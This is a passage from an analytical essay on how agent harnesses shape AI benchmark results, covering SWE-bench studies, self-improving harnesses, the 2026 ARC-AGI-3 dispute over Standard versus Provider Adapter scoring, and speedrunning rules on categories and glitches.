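Most of the empirical support comes from programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 alone gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports from open-source Python projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in one harness and 34% in another. The harnesses in such comparisons differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled grid on 100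 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The improved harness compresses the context and retries failed tool calls. The full version adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions, and the ability to roll back to an earlier state.

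The researchers calculated each model's variance across harnesses, averaged these variances, and divided by the average variance across models within each harness, which gave 7.8. *MedicalHarness* points out that the interaction enters both averages. In the A and B example, the average variance between models would be 25, even though the models tie overall. But this makes little difference here, since splitting the nine scores properly still gives 88% to the harness, 9% to the interaction and 3% to the model.

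The choice of models and harnesses matters far more. The researchers picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, then built three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so the harness was likely to account for a large share of the variation in scores. The result is still useful to someone choosing between similar models, who may gain more by working on the harness. It doesn't tell us how much of the difference between two arbitrary leaderboard entries comes from the harness, and Zhang and colleagues say the ratio isn't universal.

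They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Each comparison checks whether two models change order between two harnesses. Three of the reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved task out of 200 attempts (two runs of 100 tasks). The other three depend on gaps of at least two points, which is better evidence but still weak with this number of tasks.

The paper's practical proposal is a "Harness Card", a disclosure with seven layers that should accompany every score. It is designed for agents in general, but it's easy to apply to games:

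| Layer | What the card discloses | What this could mean for a game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its step and task budgets | Emulator version, step limit, whether the game pauses |
| Tools | The tools, their formats and error messages | Path-finder, number of presses per reply |
| Context | What the model sees and remembers | Screenshots or game memory, notes, summaries |
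| Scheduling | The agent loop, rules for retries | When a faulty reply gets a second try |
| Observability | Logs and traces | Records of screens, replies and inputs |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's output | A critic, a test of whether the hero moved |
| Governance | Permissions, human approval | When a person may step in, access to source code |

A card like this would have shown most of the differences between the 2025 Pokémon streams. It has no layer for how the builder developed the harness, so it could leave out Opus 5's coaching of Jev before the final run.

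Disclosing the harness doesn't by itself make two scores comparable. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can run every model in the same harness, which ranks the models for that harness only, or they can run at least two models, each in the same two or more harnesses.

### Evidence that the harness matters less

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with studies of agent ability if ability consistently varied less across harnesses than across models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports such a result. Bulut used a statistical model to estimate each leaderboard entry's ability from the tasks it solved and their difficulty, then split the variance in ability between model and harness.

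Across 166 entries from SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in scores, the harness for 38% and the particular pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can barely separate the model's effect from the harness's. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 entries where models and harnesses properly overlap, and the model's share rose to 81%. It was 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

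| Data | Model | Harness | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues, two models on text games | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, overlapping entries | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The top and bottom rows mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Bulut's full SWE-bench data run from October 2023 to September 2026, and the entries' success rates range from 0.4% to 79.2%. Any collection that wide contains many models like C in the invented example. The estimates are also imprecise. For the 35 overlapping entries, the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

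The interaction is small in all four rows, which makes models easier to rank. Bulut found that two models switched order between harnesses in only 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gap was small both times. Almost any reasonable harness should therefore give the same order for models that are far apart. The order is less certain for models that are close together, which are the ones people mostly argue about.

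The harness's 8% share of the variance on Terminal-Bench also understates its effect, because variance squares the differences. The typical spread between harnesses is about 30% of the spread between models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, and one model, MiniMax, scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents. Averaged over all four models, the two best harnesses were only 1.3 points apart, but they were not the best for every model.

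Some changes have almost no effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a modified agent scored between 1.50 points lower and 2.25 points higher than the original. This result covers only one modification to one agent, so it doesn't show that harnesses in general have little effect on the benchmark, and MiniMax's 18 points are good evidence that they can matter.

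A different challenge to the position paper is that better models may need less help from a harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard results on SWE-bench Verified with those of mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness. OpenHands, a more elaborate harness, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. Two other harnesses showed the same pattern. However, all three gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are measured from the same mini-SWE-agent score of 52.8%. That score appears to come from the run that Bulut discarded because its task-by-task records didn't match the reported total.

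Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's advantage over the simple harness shrank from about 6 points with older Qwen models to 2.7 with newer ones. Among the DeepSeek models, though, the oldest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the newest scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. A model may need a certain level of skill to use a complex harness at all, and may no longer need one once it improves further.

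The pattern reversed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, which asks an agent to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points. But adding only context compression to the simple harness lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries left out details it needed later.

At the other extreme, *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a very small model, one that can run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 in the paper's own harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, the model often gave up almost immediately or never used a tool.

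Which of these patterns long games will follow is unclear. Gemini completed *Blue* without most of its earlier aids, which suggests that newer models need less help with reading the screen and navigating. But a full playthrough is closer to writing a whole program than to fixing one bug, and it doesn't fit in any context window. So help with memory will probably stay valuable for longer than help with reading the screen.

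### Whether improved harnesses carry over to new games

So far, people have built most of these harnesses. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether models could do this work themselves, using the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Each model wrote a harness from a minimal starting point, used it to play five development games, read the records of its play, and revised the code. It then played, read the records, and revised once more. The researchers tested all three versions on the five development games and 20 held-out games.

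They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. This produced 27 lines of development, 81 harness versions and 2,025 game evaluations, and cost at least $18,000. Agents earn credit for completing levels and lose some of it when they use more actions than people did.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be useful or zero. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 6.5 points or more. There is stronger evidence that the development games overstated the improvement, since the two gains differed by 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

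Individual results varied widely. One revision by GPT-5.6 Sol fixed problems with memory and step limits, and the held-out score rose from 29 to 54. Scores for another line of Sol harnesses fell from 44 to 22 as the harnesses became much cheaper to run. Some of the smaller changes must be luck, since scores from ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points, but retests confirmed one large gain and one large loss.

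The models could keep an old version, but none ever did. Every revision added or removed at least 84 lines of code. When the researchers instead picked whichever of the three versions had done best on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the larger gain suggests that part of the problem is the models' failure to reject bad revisions.

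Lehmann and Vahdati also had some models play in harnesses that other models had built. Terra and Luna, two low-scoring models, still scored low in harnesses built by Sol, and even Sol scored near zero in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet. A good score required both a good harness and a good player, an interaction like the one in the A and B example.

Other studies find more transfer, but often between more similar tasks. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), agents improved on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty in 16 of 18 combinations of method and game. Transfer between games depended on the direction. Agents that had improved on a game called Hero also got better at one called Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine made them worse at Hero. In eight of the 18 combinations, agents also got worse at instances they had already seen. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found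 in *Beneath the Surface* that all 16 agents they studied became able to do some tasks but lost the ability to do others.

Outside games, *RRSI* (2026) describes a method that limits how its harness can change. The method raised the average score on unfamiliar office and professional tasks from 39.7 to 43.6, while the best rival method added 0.9 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.4 also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out tasks, from 70.2% to 73.6%. Harness improvements can therefore carry over to new tasks and to another model, but in both cases the gains were only a few points.

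Automatic harness improvement should also be compared with simply trying the task again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same budget. With no tests to check their answers, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness and 67.4% after revising it. They averaged 72.3% when they made five attempts and selected one as the best.

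Results were better on games, where the agent revised its harness separately for each game and beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. But these gains are no evidence of transfer, because the harness was adapted to the same game that produced the score. This is closer to a player learning a game through practice, and a fair comparison would count that practice as part of the run.

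## The ARC-AGI-3 dispute over which harness is fair

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which Lehmann and Vahdati let models rewrite their own harnesses, was also the subject of a public dispute in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested every model in a deliberately plain harness. In July OpenAI objected that this harness discarded the earlier reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that changing two settings nearly tripled the model's score. By September the Foundation was publishing two kinds of score for OpenAI's next model, and the best of each kind were 37 points apart.

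### The games and the score

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. No text explains the rules or the goal. The designers kept out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players have to rely on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and things fall. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

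Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. It then divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which could leak because those models run on their makers' servers. It keeps another 55 fully private for its yearly competition.

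The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with a fairly good human player. For each level the agent finishes, the formula is:

level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ agent actions)²)

To get the human figure, the Foundation ranks the testers who finished the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the one just above the middle if the number of testers is even. That is the third of four or five. An unfinished level scores zero. Each level's weight equals its number. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent finished, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

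Here is an invented game with three levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 1.5 points out of 6, or 25%. It finished levels with half the total weight, so the limit is 50% and doesn't affect its score. If it had finished those two levels in 10 and 15 actions, both level scores would have reached 1.15 and the average would have been 57.5%, which the limit would cut to 50%.

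So an agent that scores 25% may have finished most levels slowly rather than won a quarter of its games. An agent that takes five times as many actions as the human gets only 4% for the level, and the Foundation stops it at that point to save money.

The cap of 1.15 also limits the value of exploits. The paper gives the example of an agent that finds a two-action shortcut through a level that takes people 20 actions. The agent may use the shortcut, but it gains little over playing the level well. (The paper's printed equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32 per level, while its text gives the maximum as 115%. The invented game comes to 25% either way.)

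Scoring counts only actions in the game, not thinking or running code, so a harness can raise the score a great deal by helping a model work out its moves before it makes them. A score of 100% is also well above the average human tester's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that average at 48%, based on the Foundation's gameplay logs.

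### The Foundation's case for a plain harness

The Foundation wanted to measure how well a model handles tasks nobody prepared it for, like a person visiting the testing centre for the first time. Someone who knows the games can build part of the solution into a harness, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a "harness" that scored 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

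The official leaderboard was also meant to discount general preparation for this type of game, such as training on imitation ARC games or putting strategy advice in the harness. Official runs gave the model no tools and a prompt of a few sentences, which included an instruction to win the game and the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could therefore leave itself notes in its replies, but the prompt didn't suggest doing so.

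Under these conditions the leading models scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at launch with 0.5%, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similar scores for the next versions of GPT and Opus, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

To test what a better harness could do, the Foundation had also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves instead of rereading the full history. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

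The Foundation concluded that models could read the games well enough and needed only the right strategy to solve some of them. The TR87 result supports this. The Foundation also concluded that a harness's success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but its evidence for this is weaker. TR87 was not one of the three games the Duke team built its harness for, so unless the team had seen an earlier version of TR87, the gain there did carry over.

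A later figure suggests the same thing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists a similar agent by the same Duke researchers at 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on the three original games, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22. This counts against the Foundation only if the researchers had not since tuned the agent on those 22 games, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether they had.

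Better evidence supports the Foundation's broader claim that such harnesses may not help outside this kind of game. Prime Agent scored high on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but in a small test by Battleday and colleagues, it did not help Opus 5 with the hardest text games in DiG-bench.

### OpenAI's objection

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness in early July. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI published its objection on July 29.

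Its models write private reasoning before each reply. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again on each turn. Human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 screens. The sixth level of vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

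OpenAI ran Sol again on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the published comparison covers one model on 25 games. It also gives no score with only one of the settings on, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But the explanation is plausible, because a model that no longer has to reinterpret the game every turn should need less reasoning per action, and Sol used less. If some of the public games were in Sol's training data, that could have raised both scores, but it would not easily explain the gap between them.

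The figures in this exchange are easy to mix up because they come from different sets of games:

| Model | Score | Harness | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official | Semi-private |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Official | Public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's settings | Public |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official | Semi-private |

OpenAI quotes the 7.8% without saying which set of games it comes from, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that its verified leaderboard uses the semi-private games. The baseline for the 38.3% score is therefore 13.3%, which means the settings nearly tripled the score. Starting from 7.8% would make the gain look almost fivefold.

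The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two runs used different games and different harnesses, so the scores don't show which model was better. There is also no reliable way to convert scores on one set of games into scores on the other. According to the launch paper, the private games are much harder than the public ones, while according to the testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two scores in the official harness are consistent with the launch paper, but they come from a single model.

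François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, answered by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings.

The Decoder reads this as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also asks whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the models did not play under equal conditions even in the official harness, and part of Opus 5's lead came from the interface.

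### The Standard and Provider Adapter scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and said it would label the results separately from then on. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the model maker's own methods for managing a long conversation, such as compaction and preserving private reasoning. The two harnesses differ in how they handle memory, and neither includes advice on how to play.

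ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
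| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best score, and those scores came from different effort levels. When the effort levels match, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 60 points at medium. More thinking helps a lot in the Standard harness, where the model has to reconstruct the situation repeatedly, but makes almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may well be due to chance, since ARC Prize reports only one run for each setting.

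The Standard runs also cost more. At lower effort the model generates less reasoning before each action but needs more actions, and each action requires another call to the model. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every run in the table exceeded that.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting a model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the way the adapter handles the rest of the conversation may matter more than OpenAI's account of Sol suggests, at least for Astra.

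These results support OpenAI's main point better than its own experiment did, because another organisation ran the tests on non-public games. They also show how much the model itself had improved. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official harness, and two months later Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. Astra wrote each game's rules as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game state, which must be useful when only notes carry over from one turn to the next.

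Public reports often dropped the distinction between harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's launch coverage and other reports then put that figure next to Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same test. That comparison credits the model with the effect of changing the harness. No Provider Adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games appears alongside these figures, so the fairest available comparison is still between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

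### Later models

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the Foundation released on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
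| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable's 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that doesn't name the harness. It is presumably the Provider Adapter score, because it is far above Fable's Standard score.

Fable and Gemini are practically tied in the Provider Adapter but 31 points apart in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter scores are now too close to 100% to show much about which of these models is best. The Standard scores still separate the models clearly, but they partly measure how well each model manages with only its own notes. A model can be poor at that and still learn new games very well when its memory is intact.

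### Scores from the public games

The community leaderboard has had near-perfect scores since July. They cover only the public games, and most come from agents that write a program imitating the game:

| Agent | Score on the public games | Reported cost | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 | Can have a second agent build and test a working model of the game |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 | Checks proposed rules against everything recorded so far |
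| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 | Writes a Python version of the game and plans in it |
| NOOA | 85.1% | $332 | Builds reusable code for modelling games and saves what it learns |

This approach fits the scoring formula well. Once an agent has an accurate copy of a game, it can try thousands of moves in the copy without using any counted actions. It still has to discover the rules by playing, and checking each guess against old screens before making another move is a sensible way to limit the number of counted actions.

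High scores on the public games show that current models can solve them with suitable software. The scores are weak evidence about new games, because developers can study the public games for as long as they like and adjust the harness whenever it fails. ARC Prize demonstrates this with its own entry, which it describes as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The entry scored 95.3%, more than NVIDIA's NOOA. Lehmann and Vahdati, who are also among Tycho's developers, had found the same problem when models revised their own harnesses.

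Reruns can raise a score further. Suppose an agent solves each game perfectly half the time and otherwise scores zero. It would average 50% in one pass. If its developer reran the failed games once and kept the better results, the average would rise to 75% without any improvement in play. The community leaderboard has no column for the number of attempts, and ARC Prize does not normally check these scores.

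Adding a harness doesn't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code execution, and got 5.2% for $2,912. A self-improving harness whose developers include Joel Zhang and Seth Karten, both known for the Pokémon experiments, scored 20.5%. The leaderboard doesn't list the model behind each entry, so readers can't tell from it how much of the difference in scores came from the harness.

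Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness and compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%. The higher score almost certainly comes from the public games, because outside developers don't have access to the semi-private ones. If so, the 70-point difference reflects both the different harness and the different games.

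### The competition on hidden games

The Foundation's yearly competition is a better test of whether a harness carries over to new games. Entrants may build whatever they like, but their systems must run offline, within hardware and time limits, on games the entrants haven't seen.

A preview competition in the summer of 2025 used three hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions would change the image on the screen. In December 2026 the same group won the full competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The two scores come from different games, so the gain is only a rough guide to progress. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

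By then Tufa Labs had changed its method. It had taken first place at the competition's first milestone in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, an approach ARC Prize described as similar to the Duke harness. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize in the separate contest for papers with the Duke approach, which gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

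This result is strong evidence against the Foundation's early claim about unseen games, because the kind of harness it had used as its example won on hidden games. It doesn't contradict the claim about other domains. Entrants knew the format and had months to prepare for it, and the official leaderboard was meant to exclude that kind of preparation.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard (separate from the set of public games). The agent tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of actions. It kept confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remained available when its context filled up. Frieder also compressed a model with 176 billion parameters so that it could run on one graphics card for nine hours. He credits the result to many such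 choices together rather than to any single component, so the score should not be attributed to the harness alone.

### What each side gets right

The Foundation's best argument is that a score should not include help from people who know the test. Its plain harness kept most of that help out, and models' scores still rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about eight months. Discarding the models' private reasoning clearly handicapped them, but newer models made up for much of this by writing themselves better notes, a skill that the Pokémon runs showed is useful in itself.

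The Standard harness is also easier to inspect, because anyone reading a replay can see which notes the model kept, whereas the Provider Adapter passes along reasoning that ARC Prize itself calls "opaque". Under the Provider Adapter condition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each manage memory in their own way, so its rankings compare each company's model together with its software.

OpenAI's best argument is that the harness did not treat all test-takers equally. ARC Prize says in its policy that it tries to replicate the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, but people kept their thoughts from one move to the next and Sol did not. Every model used the same harness, but it hurt models more if they did most of their planning in private. OpenAI's settings contained nothing about the games, and its ordinary customers could use them too.

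OpenAI had the better case about Sol's 7.8% score. The score accurately measured how Sol performed when it lost its reasoning after every move, but it was a poor measure of how well the model could learn an unfamiliar game. The Foundation's case was stronger on harnesses designed around the benchmark, though OpenAI was not asking it to accept those. Once Chollet had distinguished general settings from custom harnesses, the two sides disagreed about little except which score should come first.

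ARC Prize's summary table still gives each model a single ARC-AGI-3 score with no harness label, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. Readers can't tell from the table whether Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% is a Standard score, which would be excellent and ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, or a Provider Adapter score, which would be mediocre.

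## How speedrunning communities define categories and rule on glitches

A speedrunning site would put GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in different categories because the two models had different help with memory. ARC Prize's summary table lists both scores in the same column. Writing category rules takes some care because players keep finding tricks the writers did not anticipate.

### The parts of a category

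A complete category definition specifies seven things. The examples below come from *Minecraft* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 adventure game in which the hero, Link, must defeat the villain Ganon. The *Ocarina* rules come from an older leaderboard on ZeldaSpeedRuns.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | *Ocarina*: reach the screen that reads "The End" |
| Start and end of timing | *Ocarina*: from confirming a new file to the first frame of the scene after the last hit on Ganon |
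| Permitted methods | *Ocarina*: one category bans "wrong warps", glitches that send Link to an unintended place |
| Game version | *Minecraft*: separate rankings for versions before 1.8 and for versions 1.16 to 1.19 |
| Platform | *Ocarina*: on the Wii, only three unmodified editions of the game |
| Seed | *Minecraft*: a new random world, or a world that the player picked in advance |
| Outside tools | *Minecraft*: players may use a program that calculates where the last portal is |

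Speedrunners can disagree even about what counts as completing a game. *Ocarina of Time* players found a way to jump to the closing credits without fighting Ganon, and makers of tool-assisted runs then argued over whether reaching the credits this way was enough. ZeldaSpeedRuns accepts either ending and specifies the frame on which the clock stops for each.

*Minecraft* players rank groups of versions separately because the game changed so much between them. In the 1.16 to 1.19 group, most use version 1.16.1, in which certain creatures more often trade away an item that players need to reach the final boss. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* instead let players use any supported version from any region, even if it is faster. In *Code is Law*, a philosophical study of speedrunning, Hemmingsen (2020) notes that runners of role-playing games often play in Japanese or Chinese without being able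 to read it, because the text boxes are shorter and scroll past sooner.

Letting runners choose the fastest version or console is fair only if they can all get it. LeKukie, a Brazilian runner of *Super Mario Bros.*, first played through an emulator on a PlayStation 2 and then on a Brazilian console that ran slightly slower than the North American one. Other players donated equipment, and in June 2026 he took the world record.

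*Super Mario Bros.*, a platform game from 1985, shows how much a rule on methods can matter. The American player Niftski holds the record in all three of these categories:

| Category | Hidden warp zones | Glitches | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any% | Allowed | Allowed | 4:54.299 |
| Glitchless | Allowed | Banned | 5:02.685 |
| Warpless | Banned | Allowed | 18:49.972 |

Warp zones in *Super Mario Bros.* are shortcuts that the designers put in the game, so they aren't glitches, and glitchless players may use them. A player who uses them needs to complete only 8 of the 32 levels. Banning them adds about 14 minutes to the record, while banning glitches adds only 8.4 seconds. The glitch rule makes far more difference in *Ocarina of Time*. Digital Trends' *How Zelda* gives an any% record of 3 minutes 54.566 seconds, while the best players need about 3 hours 40 minutes without glitches.

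*Minecraft* has separate speedrunning categories for random and set seeds. In versions 1.16 to 1.19, with glitches banned, Skycrab's random-seed record is 6:39 and KenanKardes's set-seed record is 1:29. Set-seed players choose a favourable world and can practise it without limit. Random-seed players have to find everything during the run, although they can start over until they get a good world. The same distinction applies to AI agents, since an agent that has already played a fixed world is no longer exploring it.

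Version 2 of the *Minecraft* speedrunning rulebook has one part that applies to all runs and separate parts for random seeds, set seeds, glitchless runs and glitched runs. It also has sections on modifications, macros (recorded sequences of inputs) and outside resources.

Communities disagree about outside tools. To find the last portal in *Minecraft*, a player throws objects that fly towards it and works out where their paths would cross. Since November 2021, players have been allowed to use a separate program that measures the angles and calculates the exact spot. But Hemmingsen lists "RAM-watch", monitoring values in the game's memory during a run, among the things speedrunners forbid. Under that rule, a Pokémon harness that reads the hero's position from memory would be ineligible for a human leaderboard.

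Communities also rule on preparation before a run. Players of the 2019 remake of *Link's Awakening* had banned save files made in advance, because these could reveal information from late in the game. Then somebody found a way to get the same information during a run by manipulating the game's random numbers. Zelda Dungeon's column *Zelda Runners* reports that the community held a new vote on prepared files, since the ban now only forced players through a tedious procedure.

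### Glitches and cheating

Most communities judge a trick by how the player performs it. They call it a glitch if the player triggers it with the controller in an unmodified game, and a cheat if it involves changing the game, the inputs or the evidence of the run. ZeldaSpeedRuns allows glitches unless a category's rules specifically ban them, but it prohibits tampering with the console and adding functions to a controller. Hemmingsen's list of forbidden actions is similar: modifying the hardware, modifying the code, deceiving the people who judge the run, and entering cheat codes.

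In *A Practiced Practice*, Scully-Blaker separates implicit rules from explicit ones to answer spectators, who often object that walking through a wall must be cheating too. Implicit rules are what players assume from a game's story and appearance, for example that Link can't pass through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the code permits, so players can't break them. In *Ocarina*, a well-timed sideways hop breaks only an implicit rule when it lets Link slip through the Door of Time and skip the first three dungeons.

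Hemmingsen prefers to think of the code as the game's physics. He compares a new glitch to the Fosbury Flop, Dick Fosbury's backwards high jump. Fosbury used the laws of nature in a way other jumpers hadn't, without breaking any rule of athletics. Glitches look more like cheating only because a game's physics has so many holes that a new glitch might take the player straight to the end, whereas a new technique in sport might add a few centimetres.

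Cheat codes are hard to explain under both accounts. The original programmers wrote them into the code, and players enter them with the controller in an unmodified game. Ricksand points out in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* that they would be legal if the code were the only rule, yet speedrunners reject them in every kind of run.

Hemmingsen explains the ban on cheat codes by arguing that speedrunning is above all about subverting what the designers intended, and the designers intended cheat codes to make the game easier. Runners of *Grand Theft Auto IV* may not dial the secret phone number that restores their health, but runners of *Ocarina* may use a glitch that makes Link practically invincible. The explanation fits these two games but not *Super Mario Bros.*, where any% players skip 24 levels by using warp zones that the designers also intended. The ban looks more like a separate convention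 than a consequence of any general principle.

### Hard cases

In arbitrary code execution, a player arranges ordinary game data so that it works as program instructions, then gets the game to run them. This is a glitch by the usual test, because the player needs only a controller and an unmodified cartridge. But it can change the game as thoroughly as any hack. At a charity event in 2022, a team used it to add new graphics, new music and a live chat display to *Ocarina* while the game was running. A machine called TASBot, which enters inputs far faster than a person can, sent all the data through the controller ports. A ban on "changing the game" has to refer to the copy on the cartridge, because the console's working memory changes whenever anybody plays.

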